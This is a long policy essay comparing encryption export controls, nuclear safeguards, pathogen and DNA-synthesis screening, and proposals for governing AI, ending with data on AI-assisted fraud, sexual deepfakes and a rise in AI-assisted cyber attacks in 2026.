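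The Clinton administration tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key but gave police a way to decrypt them. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted the key for that call, encrypted with its permanent key. Police with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves, recover the permanent key and decrypt the call.

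In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption while shutting out the police. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether the police-access data was genuine. Random data therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a computer could find some that worked in under an hour on average. Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought it. Foreigners had little reason to want a phone whose keys the American government held, and criminals could buy something else.

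### Bernstein and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show how easily a hash function could be turned into encryption. He sued after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code, a paper explaining the method, and even instructions in English. The department later dropped its claim over the paper.

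In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that requiring a licence before publication therefore restricted speech. The rules also gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and didn't allow applicants to challenge a refusal in court. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does and that turning source code into a working program takes only a few keystrokes.

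Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The court later withdrew the opinion (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*), so it is not binding precedent. But the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

The government had already begun to loosen its controls. In late 1996 it moved oversight of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to add a way to recover keys. The National Research Council had recommended that year that the government allow free export of 56-bit products and raise the limit as technology improved, according to Tech Monitor. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.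 In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. It also let people post free source code online if they notified the government. Some restrictions remain, including on sales to embargoed countries.

### What the delay achieved and what it cost

The controls probably slowed the spread of encryption. The National Research Council noted that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales and that very few foreign companies offered software with encryption built in. People abroad therefore often got weaker encryption or none. Supporters of the controls also noted that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted.

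Critics cited a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The Council thought that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download such software, and that major powers already used their own practically unbreakable codes. It also noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where they were free to, so lack of interest must explain some of the low use elsewhere that supporters cited as evidence. A reasonable guess is that the controls delayed ordinary users by several years, but they may have barely delayed the best-equipped foreign governments.

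The delay also left some legitimate users less secure. A multinational company told the committee that intruders had copied files from its office in China, where the export rules had hampered its use of encryption. Distributors of Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules. This made the program less useful even for checking identities, which the rules allowed.

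The rules were still causing some harm fifteen years after they ended. Many websites and browsers still supported the old 512-bit "export-grade" keys to communicate with old software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone between a browser and a website could trick them into using one of these keys. Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Logjam, disclosed two months later, exploited the same limit in another method of exchanging keys. After a week of preparatory calculations for one widely used 512-bit number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam. Browsers in the United States were exposed too, although the limit had been meant only for foreigners.

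### Which cause was enough?

Once PGP was on the internet, people could copy it freely, and the controls could no longer keep encryption from determined people such as careful spies or drug traffickers. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or phone, and the government could still regulate the companies that made those. Free copying also doesn't force a government to give up a ban. Images of child sexual abuse are just as easy to copy, and governments still prohibit them because they have no legitimate use.

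Foreign suppliers could eventually have undermined the control over ordinary products too. They were not yet strong enough in 1996, but two programmers in Australia had released free code for encrypted web connections the year before. That code later became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web used. Competition also made the controls more expensive, because an American company could lose a sale while the customer's messages became no easier to read.

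The constitutional argument alone would not have ended the controls. Even if the *Bernstein* opinion had stood, the government could probably have kept licensing finished commercial programs, or rewritten the rules to include clear criteria, deadlines and court review.

The value of encryption to defenders comes closest to explaining on its own why the controls gave way. A longer key adds almost no work for its user but multiplies the attacker's work. The MIT student's computer would need about 10^25 years to try every 128-bit key. Shops and their customers needed that protection to trade online, and the National Research Council concluded that the government should promote wide use of encryption. Even if the code had been hard to copy, it would have made sense to let most people have it. Still, that argument alone might have led only to more exceptions like the one for banks, or to another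 version of Clipper. Such compromises became much harder to defend when the people of most interest to the police could get unrestricted encryption elsewhere.

### The case for police access

The dispute is now mostly about access to encrypted data rather than exports. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups on the user's own devices, so Apple can't open them even with a court order. In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups worldwide, and it later issued a new order, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users in February 2025.

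On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance powers, confirmed that the government had served Apple with such a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the government's claim that confirming the notice would damage national security. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple had filed a second complaint by August 2026, according to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is also challenging the government.

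The government's argument should be taken seriously. A judge can authorise police to search a suspect's home, car or parcels, and the government sees no reason to treat online data differently. It says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it already had. In some cases, particularly those involving child abuse, messages and pictures may be the main evidence. If police can't obtain them with a warrant, they may have to drop the case or use more intrusive methods, such as hacking the suspect's phone.

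The main objection is that any means of opening millions of accounts is also valuable to thieves and foreign spies. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers had broken into telephone companies' networks, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Cryptographers had warned about this kind of failure for decades, though it doesn't prove that every access system will fail.

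Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once an access scheme became known. That is plausible for many criminals, who tend to use whatever is on their phones. It is much less plausible for a small group planning mass murder, which has a strong reason to find software without an access system. Police access would therefore help most against frequent, ordinary crimes and least against the rare plots that governments often cite to justify it.

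In 2022, the European Commission made a related proposal, a law against child sexual abuse that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. The European Union is still debating it. An interim law passed in July 2026 lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028, but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can unlock. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, reports that at least nine member states want the permanent law to allow searches for known and new abuse images and for grooming. The European Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

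In late November negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow "client-side scanning", in which software on a phone checks messages before encrypting them. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The next negotiations are due on 8 December.

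Supporters of scanning are trying to solve a real problem. Spain's representative said that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 child abuse videos on TikTok. But this is better evidence for checking ordinary online content than for scanning encrypted messages. Accuracy also matters more when software searches everyone's messages. In a hypothetical case where people send a billion innocent messages a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. Matching known images should cause fewer errors than using software to recognise new abuse or grooming.

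### Software and model weights

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the encryption controls as a warning about restricting AI models. They argue that AI has no chokepoint like enriched uranium, which made limits on nuclear weapons at least partly enforceable. AI's main techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public access lags the leading models by at most a few months. Governments would need increasingly broad powers over what people could publish and build to keep a restriction in place. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience.

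Downloadable weights are as hard to recall as PGP was. Foreign supply is a bigger problem for controls on AI than it was for controls on encryption in 1996, because companies such as DeepSeek already release capable general-purpose models. A country that restricts only its own developers may therefore delay access less than the old export rules did.

The legal argument is weaker for model weights. Fletcher relied on people being able to read source code, but nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation of an idea, so weights fit Nelson's description of a tool better. Researchers do publish and study weights, though, so a court might still protect some releases. *Bernstein* also has little bearing on hosted models, since limiting access to one doesn't stop anyone from publishing anything.

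The biggest difference is that encryption hides a crime, while an AI model can help carry it out, whether in fraud, hacking or a laboratory. Spreading a model can therefore increase the number of people able to cause harm, as well as their chance of escaping punishment. AI capabilities also vary more in their value to defenders. Almost everyone who uses encryption gains some protection from it, but giving everyone detailed help with dangerous viruses wouldn't protect them from an epidemic. So the failure of the encryption controls is a good reason to expect restrictions on AI models to leak, but a weak reason to think that delaying the spread of those models would be worthless.

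Large AI models also need far more computing power than PGP, which ran on a home computer. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which someone with a 100-megabit connection could download in about a day. Running it quickly would take more than a dozen specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The need for hardware only partly restricts access, because smaller models run on laptops and people can rent the larger machines by the hour. It does more to limit the size of an operation. Someone who needs one copy of the model for a week can rent a single server, but someone who wants to run 10,000 copies at once needs a large data centre, whose owner has a chance to notice.

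## How fissile material and dangerous pathogens are controlled

Anyone can study the physics of an atomic bomb, and the basic designs have been public for decades. Governments control nuclear weapons mainly by restricting access to fissile material, which is far harder to get than the knowledge. They have tried to control dangerous pathogens in a similar way, but with less success, because a pathogen can be grown from a sample too small to see.

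### Why a bomb needs a factory

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In practice, bomb makers use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. About 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which can't sustain such a reaction, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by about 1%, so separating them usually takes thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. To get 25 kg of uranium-235, a plant needs at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and closer to six in practice because some of the uranium-235 stays in the waste.

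Plutonium barely exists in nature. A reactor makes it by bombarding uranium with neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then extracts it from the used fuel, which is so radioactive that operators must work behind thick shielding. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

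Plants that produce fissile material are expensive, need specialised equipment and are hard to hide. A group without one has to steal the material or get it from a government.

### From a declaration to an inspector's visit

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check all their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, can reveal that a country has diverted material to a weapons programme, but they can't physically prevent the diversion.

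A country first declares its nuclear sites, their designs and how much material each one holds. After that, every site keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and the government reports changes to the IAEA. At regular intervals the operator measures everything on the site and calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

IAEA safeguards use a benchmark called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, which depends on how much work the material would still need before it could be used in an explosive.

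| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the assumptions behind these times, which are that the country already has a secret plant for converting the material, has practised with substitutes, and has built and tested all the other parts of the bomb. The one-month detection goal is too slow for a country that well prepared, which could finish the metal parts about three weeks before the deadline. Most countries are much less prepared. The 8 kg figure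 is also open to criticism, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

Accounts work well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for plutonium dissolved in acid. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of the years when nothing is diverted, about 260 kg would have to go missing for them to have a 95% chance of noticing. Closing the accounts more often reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

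The IAEA therefore also watches the material directly. Inspectors put seals on containers and valves, and a broken or replaced seal shows that someone has opened one. Cameras record storage pools and doorways between visits. The agency hopes to use AI to review this footage, according to *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025). During visits, inspectors compare the records with what they find, measure the radiation from randomly selected items and send samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared. If the country can't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

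For two decades inspectors looked almost entirely at what countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country also reports on mines, research and equipment manufacture, and lets inspectors into places it hasn't declared. Under its protocol, even Britain, which has nuclear weapons, must report any uranium mines that produce for a country without nuclear weapons (UK government, 2018). By about 2021, 136 countries had an Additional Protocol in force.

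Safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year and cover more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, or about €750 for each potential bomb. The IAEA has complained that funding has not kept up with demand.

### Nine nuclear-armed states, and how much credit the treaty deserves

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found those items still in peaceful use, but this finding does not cover the three countries' other nuclear material and facilities.

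North Korea is the only country to have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built a bomb. In 1992 IAEA laboratories found that its plutonium samples did not match its account of how it had made them, which suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The sampling had worked, but North Korea refused further inspections. A deal with the United States then froze its plutonium production for eight years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty a few weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice. The IAEA (2020) reported that it was still monitoring the programme without access and preparing for its inspectors' possible return.

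Safeguards also missed a trade in equipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s and used them to help Pakistan enrich uranium. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and front companies in several countries. Western intelligence services, not inspectors, exposed the network, and in 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya had also bought drawings of a warhead, but even with these and plenty of oil money, it never managed to enrich a useful amount of uranium.

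Some governments have used force when they doubted that inspections were enough. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Some historians think the first attack pushed Iraq into the larger, secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that no longer existed, and well over 100,000 people died in the war that followed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian enrichment sites, including Natanz and Fordow. Shortly before, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. For months after the attacks, inspectors could not verify where it was. Any assessment of the control regime should count these conflicts, which have been far more expensive than the inspections.

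The Non-Proliferation Treaty's contribution to the low number of nuclear-armed states is hard to measure. Only one of about 185 members without recognised weapons has built them since joining, but countries that don't want a bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one. Many had other reasons not to build one. American protection reassured Japan and West Germany, and American threats helped stop programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as apartheid was ending, before it joined the treaty.

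Still, a country is more likely to hold back if it can check that its neighbours are doing the same. Argentina and Brazil valued this enough to set up mutual inspections in 1991, years before either joined the treaty. Inspections also gave about a decade's warning of North Korea's bomb. It seems that scarce material made weapons slow to build, inspections made the work visible, and pressure from powerful countries stopped much of it. The treaty would have achieved little if the material had been easy to get.

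### Registering laboratories and the people in them

The United States applies a similar idea to pathogens through its list of "select agents", around 60 bacteria, viruses and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. It began registering transfers between laboratories in the 1990s, after a man with white supremacist links bought plague bacteria by mail. After the attacks of 2001, Congress extended control to possession. The resulting rules of December 2002, published in the Federal Register, cover possessing, using and transferring these agents.

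A laboratory that wants to work with a pathogen on the US select agent list must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. It must keep an inventory, name an official responsible for compliance, and show that its building, security plan and procedures are adequate. Everyone with access needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks for anything that legally bars them, such as a serious conviction or links to terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. Each transfer to another laboratory needs advance permission, and staff must report any theft, loss or release.

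Inspectors check a laboratory's records, locks and safety equipment, and the laboratory must produce a plan with dates for correcting any failures. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It had 8,902 active security assessments and denied access to 18 people, or about one refusal for every 500 people with approval, though the rules probably also discourage some people from applying. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review, found that the available penalties were limited and hard to match to the seriousness of a failure.

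The anthrax attacks that led to this system were probably carried out by someone it would have approved. In September and October 2001, an attacker mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland for about two decades. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. A scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

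If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had skill, a legitimate reason to handle anthrax and his colleagues' trust. Ivins kept his access until late 2007, so the new assessments did not remove him. A check for convictions can't detect a plan that someone has kept secret. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable and keep watching for warning signs. This addresses the risk from trusted staff more directly, but it relies on colleagues noticing and reporting a change in someone they like.

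There is no known attack by a person with approved access since the current rules took effect in 2003. Roughly 9,000 people have had access at any one time, for a total of about 200,000 person-years. If each person had a 1 in 67,000 chance of misusing an agent in a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no attack over that period. Sotos assumes a chance of one in a million, which is 15 times lower. We therefore can't tell from this record whether insiders are as safe as he supposed.

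### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Select agent rules restrict access to samples, but someone may be able to make some viruses without a sample. Companies produce DNA to order, and scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses. Researchers rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without proper vetting. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) use both cases to argue that the step from a digital sequence to physical DNA is the most important chokepoint in biology.

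Screening has two parts. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order, and software compares the requested sequence with a database of known pathogen and toxin sequences. A specialist reviews any worrying match and may ask for more information, refuse the order or tell the authorities. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that this comparison works best for threats that resemble something already in the database.

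Large suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily for years through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Smaller suppliers have screened less consistently, and any supplier that spends money on checks has to compete with those that don't.

A new US national policy, issued on 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers and orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software. New benchtop machines must run only jobs authorised by approved software, except for limited offline use under tested conditions. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years.

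The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies as its main gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills before Congress could extend the requirement to the whole market. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June 2026 supporting mandatory screening. Several synthetic DNA companies also signed it.

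Britain has only guidance for suppliers and customers, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A minister confirmed in February 2026 that following the guidance is voluntary (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics*, 2026). By August, ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

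The European Union may go furthest. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites a RAND Europe cost-benefit analysis which found that a mandatory rule would avoid about €6 of losses for every €1 spent. The estimated benefit was €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. These estimates depend on the assumed chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the ranking of the two policies is more reliable than the amounts.

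One large market can influence suppliers elsewhere. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule covering all sales in the United States could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium.

### What biology lacks

The amount of plutonium increases only when someone makes more in a reactor. If a worker removes 8 kg from a store, 8 kg is missing, and inspectors have some chance of noticing. Pathogens are harder to track because they reproduce. A bacterium that divides once an hour has about 17 million descendants after a day, so a scientist can take an invisible amount from a tube, grow it elsewhere and leave the tube looking the same. An inventory of pathogens therefore records where the official stocks are, but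 it can't show that nobody has other stocks. Many of these organisms can also be found in infected animals or patients.

The facilities also differ. An enrichment plant has few uses besides fuel and weapons, while thousands of ordinary laboratories have incubators and DNA equipment for work on vaccines and crops. An undeclared incubator is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme, unlike an undeclared centrifuge hall. There is also no biological counterpart to the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

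Biological weapons are still hard to make, even though their chokepoints are weaker than those for nuclear weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, but in the early 1990s it failed with both anthrax and botulinum toxin before turning to nerve gas. The need for practical laboratory skill has kept most people out, though AI may be starting to change that. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, remain optimistic about screening but accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped. They are now also looking at contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. If no single barrier is as strong as control of uranium, it makes sense to have several partial ones, because an attacker has to get past all of them and each gives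 someone a chance to notice.

### Would an IAEA for AI work?

Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international AI agency on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as an example. Under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the agency would inspect the most capable systems, require audits and limit how developers deploy them.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison for the reason Kapoor and Narayanan give, that AI has no chokepoint like enriched uranium. The essay describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. It adds that AI has uses in almost every industry and that its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or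 doesn't, and even an old one changes how others treat it.

Supporters of controls reply that advanced chips are the scarce input. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, while Nvidia dominates their design. Many of the steps used in nuclear safeguards would also apply to chips. A country could declare its data centres, chip makers could report every sale, and inspectors could count serial numbers, which is easier than measuring plutonium in acid. A training run on 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, it would need 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

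AI Frontiers finds this reply weak. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China despite strict export controls, Chinese companies may in time learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Inspectors may find the last problem the hardest because the number of chips needed can keep falling, while the physics behind the 25 kg threshold doesn't change. If the computing needed for some AI capability halved every year, a task that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,000 in five years, and a threshold set today would miss it.

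Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Centrifuges produce enriched uranium, which stays scarce because each new bomb requires more of it. Developers use chips to produce model weights, which are more like bacteria because they are easy to copy. Controlling chips can therefore delay when a capability first appears, but it does little about models that developers have already released.

Because of those models, Pan and Cheng think nuclear-style safeguards are no longer enough. They suggest treating the danger as a form of pollution and taxing each AI product globally according to how much it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Developers could reduce the tax by adding safeguards or restricting access. The tax would encourage companies to be careful without requiring anyone to count chips, but somebody would still have to measure the risk and collect the tax from developers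 in countries that refuse to join.

The claim that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium holds for finished models but is too strong for the largest training runs, at least while few companies can make the chips. An agency could plausibly inspect those runs, but it would need powers that the IAEA has never had. Nuclear safeguards are strictest for countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The companies that train the most capable AI models are mostly in two of those five, the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to start there.

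## AI-assisted fraud, fake images and cyber attacks

Most AI misuse reported today resembles gun crime in that a great many people can commit it and each incident usually harms one victim or a few. Fraud and sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) fit this pattern. Most cyber attacks do too, but occasionally one spreads to thousands of organisations.

### Fraud that mentions AI

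The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. Losses from all online crime were $20.877 billion across about a million complaints, so complaints that mentioned AI made up roughly 2% of the total and 4% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints.

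KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the main methods, including cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos of public figures or relatives. Victims can't report AI that they don't notice, and the FBI accepts that its count of $893 million may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But many of these scams would also have worked without AI, so the figure doesn't measure the harm that AI added, which could be much smaller or much larger.

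### Making banks repay the victims

Voice-cloning software runs on an ordinary computer, so restricting access to it would achieve little. Britain instead acts when the money moves. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves, for example by posing as their bank. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains. The receiving bank is the one that can spot an account criminals use to collect money, but it had little financial reason to look before the rule made it share the cost.

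In the rule's first 18 months, firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the scams it covers (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). An independent evaluation estimated that the rule reduced losses by £73 million a year and cases by about 35,000 (A&O Shearman, *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction*, 2026), which works out to around £2,100 a case. The firms with the worst records improved most, as one would expect if the cost of refunds was driving the change.

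Critics had called the rule an "expensive refund mechanism" that did nothing to stop the scams, according to Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) is fairly good evidence against that claim. It also found no significant sign that customers had become careless because they expected a refund. However, it notes that the rule was not the only reason firms tightened their controls. Frontier Economics' summary, *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, adds that some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. The £73 million is only about 6% of the £1.3 billion that Britain lost to all financial fraud in 2025.

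The rule applies whether or not the criminal used AI, so nobody has to prove that a voice was cloned. Its main gap is that social media companies don't share the cost of refunds, even though many scams begin on their platforms. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish figures at the end of the year showing which platforms fraudsters use, according to its *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

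### Sexual deepfakes and the 48-hour rule

Nobody has a complete count of sexual deepfakes, but the available estimates are large. In early 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children there had been the subject of sexual deepfakes within a year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That total includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so it covers more than most laws forbid. X restricted the tool after an outcry, which it could do because Grok's image generator was a hosted model.

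The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a signed request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must identify the image and state that the victim did not consent to it. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can fine platforms that don't comply.

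The deadline is short because images spread quickly. Unlike refunding stolen money, removing a picture limits the harm without undoing it, because strangers may remember the picture or keep copies on their phones. A slightly edited copy may not count as identical, in which case the victim has to find it and send another request. Civil liberties groups also object that the Act has no penalty for false requests, so a cautious platform may delete lawful pictures rather than investigate within two days. The duty is too new for there to be evidence comparable to Britain's on bank refunds.

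### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyber attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, which were written for security staff to test their own systems, let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion in many steps. Attackers run them on cheap open-weight models or on hosted models they access through illegal resellers.

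Japan has the clearest numbers, because companies there must report leaks of personal data to a regulator within days. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives monthly counts of leaks through unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
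| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

There have been 2,094 reports of compromised personal data in Japan since April, up from 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, even though the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate in early October was five times September's.

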